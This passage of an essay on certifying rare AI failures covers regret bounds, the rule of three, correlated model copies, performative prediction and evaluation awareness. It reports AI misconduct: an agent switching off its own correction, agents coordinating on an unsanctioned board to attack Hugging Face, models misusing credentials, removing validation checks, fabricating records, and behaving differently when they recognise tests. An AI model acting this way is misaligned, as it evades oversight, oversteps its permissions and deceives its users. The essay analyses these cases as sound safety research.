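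Two common fixes are to include the date in the input or to compare the learner with a sequence of models that changes a few times. If the sequence has K periods, the regret over T decisions grows to roughly √(KT), so ten periods make it about three times as large as one. Enlarging the class of models also adds fairly little regret, up to a point. For a finite class of M models and losses between 0 and 1, a standard algorithm has an expected regret of at most √(T · ln M / 2). Over a million decisions, this is about 1,900 for a thousand models and 3,200 for a billion. But for all the settings of a network with a billion 16-bit parameters, it is about 74 million, far more than the number of decisions.

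The downhill method avoids counting models, but its proof needs convex losses, and the losses of neural networks are not convex in their parameters. Christiano acknowledged this but expected something similar to hold in practice, with the learner compared to the best model that training can find. He said that the experiments he knew of were consistent with that. He added that if training can't find the best model, this holds back aligned and unaligned systems alike. His expectation is a reasonable basis for research, but a developer who relies on it has evidence from past training runs rather than a proof.

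### Predicting the number of mistakes

Spelda and Stritecky (2025), in *Unpredictability of AI Alignment Is Not Always Bad for AI Safety*, raise a different difficulty. When some model in the class is always right, online learning theory can limit the total number of mistakes a learner makes. The best achievable limit is called the Littlestone dimension. For example, suppose a cut-off is hidden somewhere among 1,023 numbered points, and the learner must say which side of it a given point lies on. An opponent can ask about the middle point, declare the answer wrong whichever it was, and repeat this in the half that remains. This forces ten mistakes, and a good learner never makes more, so the dimension is 10.

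Under a widely held assumption in complexity theory, nobody can compute the dimension of a general class in polynomial time, or even approximate it to within a constant factor. Spelda and Stritecky treat a language model's reply as a series of such predictions, each of which may depart from the safe reply. They conclude that a developer may be unable to predict how many departures will occur. They see some benefit in this, because an attacker without the safe replies can't calculate the number either.

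The first half of the argument is weaker than it may appear, because a limit can be valid without being the best one. A learner that starts with M models and follows the majority of those not yet refuted makes at most log₂ M mistakes, since each mistake eliminates at least half of the remaining models. This limit is easy to calculate, but for the billion-parameter network it is 16 billion mistakes, which is too high to be useful to a developer. Attackers don't need to calculate a mistake bound. They try prompts until one works, and Spelda and Stritecky themselves cite work showing that a prompt that breaks one model often breaks others.

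### A system that disables its own correction

Every regret bound assumes that the next round takes place, with its feedback and update. An agent with enough access could stop that process, and nothing would correct it afterwards. One such error would be enough, yet it would add at most 1 to the total loss. Buhl and colleagues note that their safety case may need separate evidence that the agent won't switch off its online training.

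Christiano answers that such an error is high-stakes by definition, so low-stakes alignment was not meant to cover it. For these errors he hoped to train models that stay well away from anything irreversible, which may be easier than getting every decision right. This answer is consistent, but it requires a developer to establish that the stakes are low before she can use the regret bound. An offline data centre, restricted permissions and a reset she controls are evidence of that, but they come from security engineering, and no learning theorem can show whether the agent could get round them.

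### Asking before acting

Cohen and colleagues designed a learner for settings where a single mistake may be irreversible. It imitates a human demonstrator and leaves the choice of action to her whenever plausible models of her predict different actions, rather than waiting for her to correct it. There is no separate training phase, and the environment never restarts.

The learner updates its weights on possible models of the demonstrator whenever she acts, and shortlists them by the same α rule as the guardrail of Bengio and colleagues, a later work of which Cohen was also an author. For every possible action, the learner then takes the lowest probability that any shortlisted model assigns to it. Suppose there are three such models of a driver:

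| | Brake | Steer | Accelerate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90% | 10% | 0% |
| Model B | 70% | 25% | 5% |
| Model C | 80% | 20% | 0% |
| Lowest | 70% | 10% | 0% |

The learner brakes with probability 70 per cent, steers with probability 10 per cent, and asks the driver the remaining 20 per cent of the time. It never accelerates by itself, because two of the models give accelerating zero probability. If the correct model is on the shortlist, the learner can't choose any given action by itself more often than the driver would.

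As with the guardrail, the theorems assume that the true model is somewhere on the full list. If its prior weight is w, it stays on the shortlist for ever with probability at least 1 − α/w. The learner also asks less and less often. If θₜ is the probability that it asks at step t, and there are |A| possible actions, the expected sum of θₜ³ over all time is at most

s = |A| · α⁻³ · (24/w + 12)

The sum could not stay finite if the learner went on asking at a steady rate.

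The main theorem concerns any bad event that would have had a low probability p had the demonstrator acted throughout the first t steps. It also requires that the environment and the demonstrator react to an action in the same way whoever chose it. The probability that the event happens under the learner, while the true model stays on the shortlist, is at most

t²s / ( ln x − 3 ln ln(1 + x^(1/3)) )³, where x = t²s / (27p)

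This limit approaches 0 as p does, without any assumption about the distribution of inputs. Unlike regret bounds, the theorem also holds without a cap on how bad the event is. That is a real advance for safety, since people keep the worst events rare for good reasons and an imitator should keep them rare too.

However, the limit approaches 0 extremely slowly. In an easy case with two actions, a prior weight of one half on the true model and α = 1/40, which keeps that model on the shortlist with probability 95 per cent, s is about 7.7 million. Even for a single step, the formula then gives a probability below 1 only if p is less than about 10⁻⁸⁶. A simpler argument from the same construction gives a much tighter limit for short runs. While the true model is on the shortlist, each action is at most 1 + θₜ times as probable as under the demonstrator, and this factor is never more than 2. Over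 ten steps, the probability of a bad event can therefore grow by a factor of at most 1,024, which turns one in a million into about one in a thousand. The developer must still add the chance that the true model drops off the shortlist. At 5 per cent, that chance would be far larger than one in a thousand, so she would need a far smaller α, and the learner would have to ask more often.

In practice the learner may need much less help than the theorem allows. Cohen and colleagues simulated a travel agent who recommends restaurants to three clients, each of whom leaves once the recommendations clearly stop matching their tastes. The learner had about half a million models of the agent to choose from, and α was 10⁻¹⁴. In 20 runs of 32,768 steps, the learner asked for help about 487 times per run, or roughly 4 per cent of the recommendations, and no client left. The theorem's limit on the sum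 of θₜ³ in this case is about 2 × 10⁵⁰.

The simulated agent was on the list by construction. Cohen and colleagues say that putting a real person on the list will often be infeasible, because a computational model of a demonstrator never matches her exactly. They also give no general advice on estimating w, which one needs to set α. They think a close approximation would plausibly be enough if it also made the bad events unlikely, but they don't prove this.

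The worry is that all the models on the list might share a mistake. Suppose a chatbot imitates a pharmacist who always asks about kidney disease before she recommends ibuprofen, and no model on the list includes that habit. Because the models all recommend ibuprofen, the chatbot does too, without consulting the pharmacist.

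## How many tests a rare catastrophe requires

A developer can count failures on a certification sample before release or in random checks afterwards. If failures are rare enough, she learns little from either count, even if the distribution never changes. Advocates of fixed-distribution guarantees and advocates of world models can therefore disagree, even without distribution shift, about whether a bound on an average can establish a failure rate as low as safety requires.

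### The rule of three

If a system fails each test independently with probability p, it passes all n tests with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. After a clean run, the 95 per cent upper limit on p is the value at which such a run would have had only a 5 per cent chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ ln(20)/n ≈ 3/n

By the statistical rule of three, a developer who sees no failures in 3,000 tests can claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most one in a thousand. Hoeffding's bound is looser and would require about 1.5 million tests without a failure for the same claim.

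A theorem that assumes only independent tests from a fixed distribution cannot give an upper limit on the failure rate below about 3/n, at 95 per cent confidence, after n tests without a failure. Suppose a method reported a limit of 2/n. A system with a true failure rate of 2.5/n has an 8 per cent chance of passing all n tests, and the reported limit would then be false. That exceeds the 5 per cent chance of error that 95 per cent confidence allows. The same minimum applies to PAC-Bayes bounds.

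The system must be much better than the failure rate the developer wants to certify to have a good chance of passing every test. If its true failure rate is a third of that rate, it still has a 63 per cent chance of failing at least one test. A single failure raises the upper limit on the failure rate to about 4.7/n, where n is the number of tests, and the developer then needs 58 per cent more tests to make the same claim.

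### Aircraft, cars and chatbots

The best-known target for civil aircraft is less than one catastrophic failure condition in a billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that this is less extreme than it sounds, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10 per cent chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems. The official figure excluded software faults, but they thought it unreasonable to exempt software when everything else on board had to meet a numerical target. By the rule of three, showing that a system meets the target would take three billion flight hours without such a failure, or more than 340 years for 1,000 aircraft flying day and night.

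In the same year, Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a stricter target of one failure in a billion ten-hour flights. A system that just met it would run for ten billion hours on average before failing. Even if engineers tested 10,000 copies at once, they would wait an average of 114 years for the first failure. Butler and Finelli found an exception for systems that receive few inputs and are quick to test. If a system acts once a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected wait drops to 16 days. This exception does not cover flight controllers, which handle ten or more inputs every second.

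Autonomous cars are naturally compared with human drivers, and in the United States in 2013 there were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, calculated that autonomous cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that they do no worse. That would take a hundred cars about 12.5 years, driving around the clock at 25 miles per hour. If the cars killed people at the same rate as human drivers, measuring that rate to within 20 per cent would take 8.8 billion miles, with 96 deaths along the way. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so the equivalent test for injuries would take about four million miles without one. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone can't demonstrate safety from fatal crashes before the cars go on sale. A large commercial fleet may cover the distance later,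 but the public would be exposed to the risk while it did.

A chatbot with a billion weekly users gives at least a billion answers a week. At one failure per million answers, it would fail about a thousand times a week, and certifying even that rate takes three million tests without a failure. A company can easily generate three million answers, but somebody has to judge them. At a minute each, that takes 50,000 hours, or about 25 years of work for one person. An automatic grader is faster, but if it wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000, it will raise 300 false alarms, and people must check them all to confirm that there were no failures.

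Ruling out a failure that must not happen even once takes even more tests. If people will use a system N times, and society accepts a probability q of any catastrophe over all those uses, the failure rate per use can be at most about q/N. Certifying that rate takes 3N/q tests with no failures. If q is 1 per cent, the developer needs 300 such tests for every future use of the system. So counting test failures can't certify a widely used product against such a catastrophe, even if the distribution never changes.

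Repairing each fault as it appears doesn't help enough either. Littlewood and Strigini describe tests of a command-and-control system in which engineers fixed faults as they found them. After 40 failures, the total testing time was 22 times the estimated average time to the next failure, and after 130 failures it was 70 times. Frequent faults show up early, so later faults take longer to find and fixing them improves the system less. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and only another long run without failures would give much confidence that it had not. Further training of a language model carries the same risk and would need the same retesting.

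### Losses with no upper limit

An average can also hide how bad the failures are. Suppose one chatbot makes a £10 mistake in every thousand answers, and another makes a £10 million mistake in every billion. Each loses an average of a penny per answer. A million tests would reveal about a thousand of the £10 mistakes but would have a 99.9 per cent chance of missing the £10 million one, in which case the measured loss would be zero. A valid upper limit has to allow for mistakes the sample may have missed. If £10 million is the largest possible loss, the limit after a million tests with no mistakes is £10 million × 3/1,000,000, or £30 per answer, which is 3,000 times the true average.

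If losses have no upper limit, no number of tests without a loss can support a limit on the average loss. If a developer reports a limit of L after n such tests, the system could still lose 2nL on one answer in every n and nothing on the rest. Its average loss would then be 2L, yet it would pass all n tests about 37 per cent of the time. This works for every L and every n, so no formula based on the sample alone can be right 95 per cent of the time.

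Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues could cap a language model's prediction loss by mixing a little random guessing into its predictions, but nobody can cap the death toll of an epidemic that way. A developer could count every loss above £1 billion as £1 billion, but then the ruin of a company and the ruin of a country would count the same in the certificate. She could instead certify separately how often losses exceed £1,000, £1 million and £1 billion. This is more informative, and the rule of three applies to each threshold, but it still limits only how often losses exceed £1 billion, not how large those losses are.

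### Copies that fail together

So far we have assumed that the tests are independent, which is the more neglected half of the i.i.d. assumption. Independence is harder to justify for deployed AI because a company runs thousands or millions of copies of the same model. The copies have the same weights, so a prompt that makes one fail will probably make the others fail too.

In July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, based on several models, in a test of hacking ability. Each was supposed to work in isolation. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, reports that about 1,200 of them communicated through an unsanctioned message board and about 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

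The 58 per cent obtained by dividing 700 by 1,200 is not a failure rate, because the 1,200 agents that had found the board were not a random sample. As a share of all the agents launched, 700 is a few per cent at most, and a developer could not expect even that rate to recur. If 20,000 agents had each joined independently with a probability of 3.5 per cent, about 95 per cent of repeated runs would produce between 650 and 750 attackers. But when agents recruit one another, a repeat might produce none, or several thousand. For estimating how often such attacks happen, the episode is therefore closer to one observation than to 20,000.

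Correlation between failures doesn't change their average rate, but it does change their practical effect. A thousand failures a week and 52,000 failures on a single day, when every copy meets the same bad input, give the same yearly total, but hospitals or banks could cope with the first pattern far more easily. Correlation also reduces the number of independent tests in a certification sample. If a developer makes three million test prompts by writing a thousand variants of each of 3,000 templates, and the variants of a template always pass or fail together, she effectively has only 3,000 tests, and her limit is one failure in a thousand rather than one in a million.

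Engineers have long hoped to use redundancy to avoid this arithmetic, as in the earlier example of two obstacle detectors. For software, separate teams write two versions of the same program. Littlewood and Strigini report that in experiments this improved reliability, but by much less than if the versions had failed independently. One reason is that some inputs are harder than others. If 1 per cent of inputs are hard, and each version fails on a tenth of those and on nothing else, each fails once in a thousand inputs. Both fail together once in 10,000, a hundred times as often as if their failures were independent. Measuring the dependence directly would mean waiting for joint failures, which are also rare events that take many tests to count. Two copies of one model, with one checking the other, should do worse than two programs by separate teams.

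### Extrapolating from the worst test cases

A test that a model passes can still show how close it came to failing. Jones, Tong and colleagues used this information in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) to forecast failures in deployments much larger than their test sets. Language models choose their words partly at random, so a query that the model refuses once may get dangerous instructions on the thousandth attempt. The researchers call the chance that a query produces the unwanted behaviour the query's elicitation probability. They can often calculate it from the model's word probabilities, without waiting for a failure.

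Let Q(n) be the level of elicitation probability that only one query in n reaches or exceeds, which serves as a forecast for the most dangerous of n queries. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, suggests that for many distributions −log Q(n) falls as a power of n. Jones and colleagues fit this curve to the ten highest elicitation probabilities in the test set and extend it to larger n. Suppose the worst query in a hundred has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁶ and the worst in a thousand has one of 10⁻⁴. Then −log₁₀ Q(n) has fallen by a third, from 6 to 4. If it keeps falling by a third with every tenfold increase in n, it reaches 2.67 at 10,000 queries and 1.78 at 100,000. The forecast for the worst of 100,000 queries is therefore 10^(−1.78), or about 1.7 per cent.

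The method was tested on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 machine-written queries for each. It used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72 per cent of the time. It was too low in 34 per cent of cases, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. These are good results for events that the test set does not contain. But the average error was 1.7 powers of ten, so the 28 per cent of forecasts that were off by more than a factor of ten must have had an average error of at least 3.5 powers of ten.

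The experiments also showed that the chance of at least one harmful output over a whole deployment can be high even when no single query has a high elicitation probability, because many small chances add up. Forecasts of this overall chance based on 1,000 queries were off by 1.3 orders of magnitude on average.

Jones and colleagues assume that deployment queries come from the same distribution as the test queries, and that the test set is large enough for its top ten to lie on the final stretch of the curve. They give no confidence limits, and they forecast only up to a thousand times the size of the test set. The curve also can't reveal a failure that shows no signs in milder cases. If one exact phrasing outside the test set always triggers a disaster and similar phrasings never do, the top ten will be the same as if that phrasing were harmless.

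### Estimating rare outputs from a model's internals

A developer who can run a model as often as she likes and inspect its internal state has further options. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) compared them on three small language models, with one, two and four layers, using eight exactly defined random sources of text. The task was to estimate how often a model would rank a particular token as the most probable next one. Wu and Hilton chose tokens for which this happens between once in 100,000 inputs and once in a billion, and got the true rates from about 4.3 billion random inputs. Each method could run the model only 65,536 times, so plain counting would almost always have returned zero.

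*Importance sampling* draws inputs from a different distribution, in which the rare output is more common, and then reweights the results to correct for the change. For example, if a trigger normally appears once in a billion inputs and the new distribution produces it once in a hundred, 65,536 draws will contain about 655 failures. Each failure gets a weight of one ten-millionth, so the average over all draws is about one in a billion, which matches the true rate. The method relies on the search finding the triggers, and if it finds none, the estimate is zero.

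Wu and Hilton's alternative, activation extrapolation, does not require finding a trigger. In their main version, they record the model's internal activations just before the output and split each one into two uncorrelated parts. They then pair every first part with every second part, which turns 65,536 real activations into about 4.3 billion artificial ones, and count how many would produce the rare output. This pairing is valid if the parts are independent, but uncorrelated parts are not always independent.

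Importance sampling and activation extrapolation both performed better than plain sampling, and importance sampling was generally the better of the two. Wu and Hilton remained interested in activation extrapolation because it might work where nobody can find a trigger, and because a developer could train a model to lower its estimated probability of catastrophe.

Later work on the same benchmark makes the ranking less clear. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, point out that Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates using known true probabilities, which a developer would not have. Without the adjustment, importance sampling often returned exactly zero for the rarest tokens, while activation extrapolation tended to overestimate probabilities, most of all for the rarest tokens. Parulekar and Liu's own method breaks a rare event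 into a chain of more common ones. If an event requires nine steps, and a tenth of the remaining cases pass each step, its probability is one in a billion, but estimating each step takes only a modest sample. The method's estimates were less biased than those of activation extrapolation but varied more from token to token, and some were serious underestimates.

When overestimates and underestimates were penalised about equally, the new method did best on two of the three models and roughly tied on the third, but activation extrapolation did best when underestimates were penalised more heavily. A safety engineer should usually prefer an estimator that errs high, and should worry most about one that returns zero. But an estimator that tends to err high can still err low, and none of these methods gives a proven upper limit on the true rate for a trained language model. The tests also used single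 tokens, tiny models and text sources that the researchers could specify exactly, which they couldn't do for a chatbot's traffic.

Angell and colleagues, whose work Parulekar and Liu describe, study a more realistic case. They estimate how often a model's full answer to a fixed query would be harmful. They push the model's internal activations in an unsafe direction so that it produces harmful answers more often, then reweight those answers to estimate the original rate. This takes far fewer samples than simply counting how often the unmodified model gives harmful answers, but each estimate covers only one query.

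### Searching for failures

Developers can also search for failures deliberately, without estimating how often they occur. Uesato and colleagues took this approach in 2018 to study rare failures in autonomous driving, and Jones and colleagues cite that work as a forerunner of their own. Today developers search for prompts that break a language model's safeguards, or fine-tune the model to bring out hidden behaviour.

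A search that finds a failure proves that the failure exists, and the developer can then fix it. But Jones and colleagues note that a search may find failures too rare ever to occur in use, and may miss real ones by looking in the wrong place or stopping too early. So it is hard to estimate how much risk remains when a search finds nothing. Suppose a search had a 90 per cent chance of finding a catastrophic prompt if one existed. An engineer who thought there was a 50 per cent chance that such a prompt existed would lower that to 9 per cent after the search failed. This result depends on the 90 per cent figure, which a developer can estimate by planting flaws and counting how many the searchers find, but only by assuming that real flaws are no harder to find than planted ones.

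Forecasting can make a search more efficient. Jones and colleagues used their curves to choose between many queries from a cheap model and fewer from an expensive one. They chose correctly 63 per cent of the time, and 79 per cent of the time when the two options differed by more than a factor of a hundred. Always picking the option that was more often right would have succeeded 54 per cent of the time overall.

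### What engineers know before the tests

The rule of three treats the test record as the only evidence. In a mailing-list message quoted by Jones (2025) in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Strigini wrote that the RAND calculation's conclusion is right for someone whose only evidence of safety is how far the vehicle has driven without an accident. Engineers usually know more than that, and Bayesian reliability assessment lets them include that knowledge.

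If failures arrive at a constant but unknown rate, Littlewood and Strigini show that after t₀ hours without a failure, the probability of a further t clean hours is

( (b + t₀) / (b + t₀ + t) )^a

where a and b describe the engineer's belief before the test, roughly as if she had already seen a failures in b hours. For an engineer who starts with no knowledge, this becomes t₀/(t₀ + t). A system that has run for a thousand hours without failing then has an even chance of running for another thousand, which is much less than most people would guess. To give it an even chance of lasting a billion hours, she would have to watch it for a billion.

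A strong prior belief removes the need for long tests, but almost all of the resulting confidence then comes from the belief. An engineer with a = 1 and b = 999,000 starts out giving the system an even chance of lasting 999,000 hours. A thousand hours of testing without failure raise that figure only to a million, so she has to justify her initial confidence in some other way.

A good record in earlier projects is weaker evidence than it seems. If an engineer starts out knowing nothing about a development method, and it then produces ten sufficiently reliable systems out of ten, the probability that the next one is also reliable enough is 11/12. A one-in-twelve chance of missing the reliability target is far too high for an aircraft. Littlewood and Strigini judged that combining such a record with a long test without failures would help, but not dramatically. Proofs can provide stronger prior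 evidence if the world model they rely on is right.

Littlewood later developed a more promising approach with John Rushby, which gets its strength from the way engineers build the system. A complex channel A does the work, while a second channel B is so simple that it may contain no faults at all. The system fails only if both do, so

P(system fails) ≤ P(A fails) × P(B contains a fault)

Multiplying the probabilities is valid here, although it was not for the two versions of one program, because whether B contains a fault does not vary from input to input. An input that is hard for A therefore can't make a fault in B more probable. If A fails once in 10,000 uses, which takes 30,000 failure-free tests to certify, and there is a 1 per cent chance that B contains a fault, the system fails at most once in a million uses. *Littlewood and Rushby’s Approach Through Specialist Architecture* explains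 that an assessor will rarely know the true probability of a dangerous failure, but the architecture determines the form of the calculation, which is simple arithmetic.

The assessor still has to justify the 1 per cent, and her doubts about A and B must not share a source, such as a mistake in the specification both channels follow. For a robot, B might be a small program that cuts the speed whenever anything comes too close, and engineers could hope to verify it completely. It is hard to think of a program that recognises all harmful medical advice and is simple enough to be free of faults. Like world-model guarantees, this approach therefore helps most where a safety specification is easy to write.

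### A test that would settle the dispute

Counting failures can certify a failure rate of one in a thousand or, with effort, one in a million, but it can't certify that a widely used system will never cause a catastrophe. We don't yet know whether forecasts and internal estimates can reliably go further. A company with a large chatbot could test this by drawing a million queries at random from one week's traffic and using them to set 95 per cent upper limits on behaviours too rare for a sample of that size to show. Automatic graders, backed by people, would then screen all the other answers from that week. Using the same week for both steps would keep distribution shift from affecting the result. A behaviour that occurs once in 100 million answers would appear about ten times in a billion, often enough to reveal a limit that was far too low.

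A limit that held for one behaviour would be weak evidence that the others are reliable. If the limits held for all 29 unrelated behaviours tested, the company could say with 95 per cent confidence that they hold at least 90 per cent of the time, because 0.9²⁹ is just under 5 per cent. That would be good evidence that certificates can set limits well below 3/n on the rates of failures of the kind tested. If the true rates often exceeded the limits, developers would have to rely on world models, proofs or simple backup systems for assurance about rare failures.

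The experiment could include only failures mild enough to be allowed to happen ten times. A developer who applied its result to catastrophes would have to assume that they follow the same curve as the milder failures, and she could not check that assumption by waiting for ten catastrophes.

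## Whether the distribution can stay fixed after deployment

The experiment on rare failures draws both samples from one week, because traffic in another week might differ. A guarantee that assumes a fixed distribution loses that protection once the product is on sale. Pathak would assume that inputs keep coming from the distribution the developer sampled, while Dalrymple and colleagues tell developers to assume the opposite. The distribution would change with seasons and fashions anyway. Changes caused by the system's use are harder to deal with. Its outputs alter the world its inputs come from, people look for inputs that make it fail, and it may behave differently when it can tell a test from real work.

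### Predictions that change what they predict

A bank that expects a borrower to default charges her a higher interest rate, which makes her more likely to default. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, use this example to introduce models whose predictions influence the outcomes they predict. They write D(θ) for the distribution that results from using a model with parameters θ. What matters after deployment is the performative risk, the model's expected loss on the distribution it brings about itself:

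PR(θ) = E[ ℓ(Z; θ) ], with Z drawn from D(θ)

A sample that the bank collected before it had the model, or under an older version, comes from a different distribution. To limit the difference, Perdomo and his co-authors assume that similar models have similar effects:

W( D(θ), D(θ′) ) ≤ ε · ‖θ − θ′‖

Here W is the earth mover's distance, the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other, where work is the amount of probability moved times the distance it moves. ε measures how sensitive the distribution is to changes in the model.

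Developers usually respond to a shift by retraining on the newest data, which shifts the distribution again. The paper proves that each round of retraining multiplies the distance between any two starting models by at most εβ/γ, where β limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change and γ is the least amount by which the loss curves upwards. If ε is smaller than γ/β, this factor is below 1 and retraining settles on a single model. The paper calls that model *performatively stable* because retraining on the data it generates produces the same model.

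Suppose a bank assigns one default probability θ to a group of borrowers, and the group's actual default rate is 5 per cent plus 0.4θ. With squared error as the loss, β equals γ, so retraining converges whenever ε is below 1. Here ε is 0.4. The bank first predicts 5 per cent and observes 7. It retrains, predicts 7 and observes 7.8, then predicts 7.8 and observes 8.1. The gap between the predicted and observed rates shrinks by 60 per cent each time, and the two converge at 8.3 per cent.

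The stable model is accurate, but its predictions make more borrowers default. Without their effect, 5 per cent of borrowers would default, so the predictions cause two in five of the defaults that remain. Squared error doesn't count those defaults as harm, because it measures only how well the bank predicts. A developer who wants a safety guarantee has to include the harm in the loss, and a stable model won't necessarily keep that loss low.

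The framework is fairly encouraging for certification. It assumes that a given model produces the same distribution whenever it is used. If so, a sample drawn after deployment comes from the distribution the model will continue to face, and the ordinary bound applies until the next update. The developer can also allow for an update in advance. When the bank moves its prediction from 5 to 7 per cent, the default rate can rise by at most 0.4 × 2, or 0.8 percentage points.

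### When retraining never settles

The conditions are strict, and Perdomo and colleagues give counterexamples in which retraining never settles on a model once any one condition fails. One of these works like a navigation app that predicts whether a road will be jammed. If the predicted chance of a jam is below a half, everyone takes the road and it jams. Otherwise everyone avoids it and it stays clear. An app that retrains each night on that day's traffic alternates between predicting a jam and predicting a clear road. It is wrong every day, although each new model would have predicted the previous day's traffic correctly.

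Sudden responses like this are common where people act on a threshold. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) gives the example of schools that offer extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a cut-off. In data from Wisconsin, the actual chance of graduating jumps at the cut-off. The paper also cites a recent proof that finding a single stable model can be computationally intractable when the response is strong, even if it is smooth.

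One remedy is to choose at random among several models. If an online learner produces models θ₁ to θ_T with a given regret, a system that picks one of them at random for each prediction is stable to within Regret/T. Stable here means that no single model would have had a noticeably lower average loss on the same data. The result holds without any assumption about how people respond, which is a large improvement on the earlier theory. In the traffic example, a learner that takes small steps would keep the predicted chance of a jam near one half, and the road would jam on about half the days. The mixture is stable because no fixed prediction would have done better on those days, but its predictions don't help drivers.

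Stability therefore concerns retraining, and a safety certificate still requires measuring the risk. The theorem also assumes low regret, which no one has proved for large neural networks.

### People who look for failures

Some people change their inputs on purpose. In a simulation by Perdomo and colleagues, loan applicants alter features such as their number of open credit lines, weighing a better score against the effort of the change. Under the simulation's formula for effort, applicants shift each feature in proportion to the weight the model gives it. A small change to the model then produces a small change in behaviour, as the sensitivity condition requires. The survey *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (2025) notes that this smoothness assumption replaces a description of what the applicants want.

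Another survey, *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), points out that adversarial attacks fit the same framework, since an attacker also changes an input to get a different result. They fit the definition of D(θ), but they are unlikely to satisfy the smoothness condition. Once somebody has posted a working jailbreak, others can copy it with almost no effort. A patch that barely changes the model can make everyone who used that prompt switch to another overnight.

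Unlike the weather, attackers also respond to a system's failures, and this matters more than the size of the shift. A jailbreak becomes more common because it works, whereas the amount of snow doesn't depend on how well a camera system handles it. Suppose a chatbot receives 100 kinds of hostile prompt in equal numbers, and 99 of them always fail while one always succeeds. A random sample of hostile prompts gives a success rate of about 1 per cent. If people copy the successful kind so that it grows tenfold each week while the others stay level, the success rate rises to 9 per cent after one week, 50 per cent after two and 91 per cent after three.

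The developer's certificate was correct for the first week. If she now blocks that kind of prompt and draws a new sample, she may find no successful attacks, but this shows only that the next one hasn't spread yet. The attackers will design it against the system she has just certified, so her sample can't represent it.

A developer can look for the next attack herself. OpenAI gives automated auditors a large amount of computing power to search for misbehaviour. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that the auditors caught models using other people's credentials to finish a task, removing validation checks that were in the way, and fabricating records without telling the user. But according to РБК-Украина's *OpenAI обнаружила слепую зону безопасности ИИ* (2026), the auditors' results depend on their access and resources and do not show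 how often such faults occur in real use. The results therefore can't supply the failure rate that a certificate reports.

Farina and Perdomo's theorem applies to attackers because it allows any response. But like any regret bound, it guarantees little if attackers can find a weakness in every model in the class.

### Telling a test from real use

A model that recognises tests could behave well in them and badly elsewhere. Whether it can recognise them depends on how the developer chose the test cases. If tests and real cases come from the same distribution, any rule that labels inputs "test" or "real" must apply the label "test" equally often to both, because the label depends only on the input. This holds for a simple keyword filter and for the most capable model. So if a model applies the label "test" more often to tests than to real cases, the two distributions differ, and the gap between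 the two rates is a lower bound on the total variation distance between the distributions.

A model's suspicions of being tested show that the test and deployment distributions differ only if they are more frequent in one setting than the other. A model that suspects a test in one in ten conversations in both settings provides no evidence of a difference. The distributions may also differ even if a model fails to recognise tests, since a more capable model might notice what this one missed.

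*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 language models can tell evaluations from real use. The researchers, from the LASR Labs research programme and AISI, collected 413 transcripts of evaluations and 333 of real use, and asked each model directly which were which. They report the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen evaluation gets a higher "test" score than a randomly chosen real case. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where guessing would give 0.5. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, and the newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each did better than the same company's older ones.

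If the total variation distance between two distributions is t, no classifier can distinguish them with an AUROC above 1 − (1 − t)²/2. An AUROC of 0.76 therefore implies a distance of at least 0.31, and 0.89 implies at least 0.53, ignoring sampling error. Adding that much to a certified limit on the rate of harmful answers would make the limit useless.

These figures compare public benchmarks with publicly shared conversations, so they don't measure the gap for any one company's product. Part of the apparent skill may also come from responding to which model wrote the transcript. Li and colleagues found that this model's identity explained 11 per cent of the variation in scores on real transcripts, mostly because of its style. They regard the results of direct questioning as an upper limit on what a model would notice unprompted, provided that it answers honestly.

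A study by Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen, which OpenAI cites and Infobae describes, comes closer to a direct comparison. They matched a safety test of whether models heed warnings with similar situations in anonymised logs from Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. Across six models, the share of cases in which a model wrote in its reasoning that it was being tested ranged from 57.0 to 83.7 per cent in the test and from 4.6 to 23.5 per cent in the logs, a gap of at least 33.5 points for every model. The matching was only approximate, so some of the gap may reflect differences in the tasks, but those are also differences between the test and deployment distributions.

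Models seem to be recognising tests more often. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that the share of cases in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 voiced suspicion rose from 20 to 80 per cent during training. In the June 2026 system card for Mythos 5, Anthropic described rates of evaluation awareness as "significant, and not always verbalized". Silent recognition is harder to count. For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic used interpretability tools to look for internal signs that the model took a situation to be a test and let this shape a choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43 per cent of audit transcripts reached the scoring threshold for this, compared with 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1. It also criticises the Mythos 5.2 system card for unclear wording and for hardly estimating how much the model's behaviour changed.

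### Whether recognition changes behaviour

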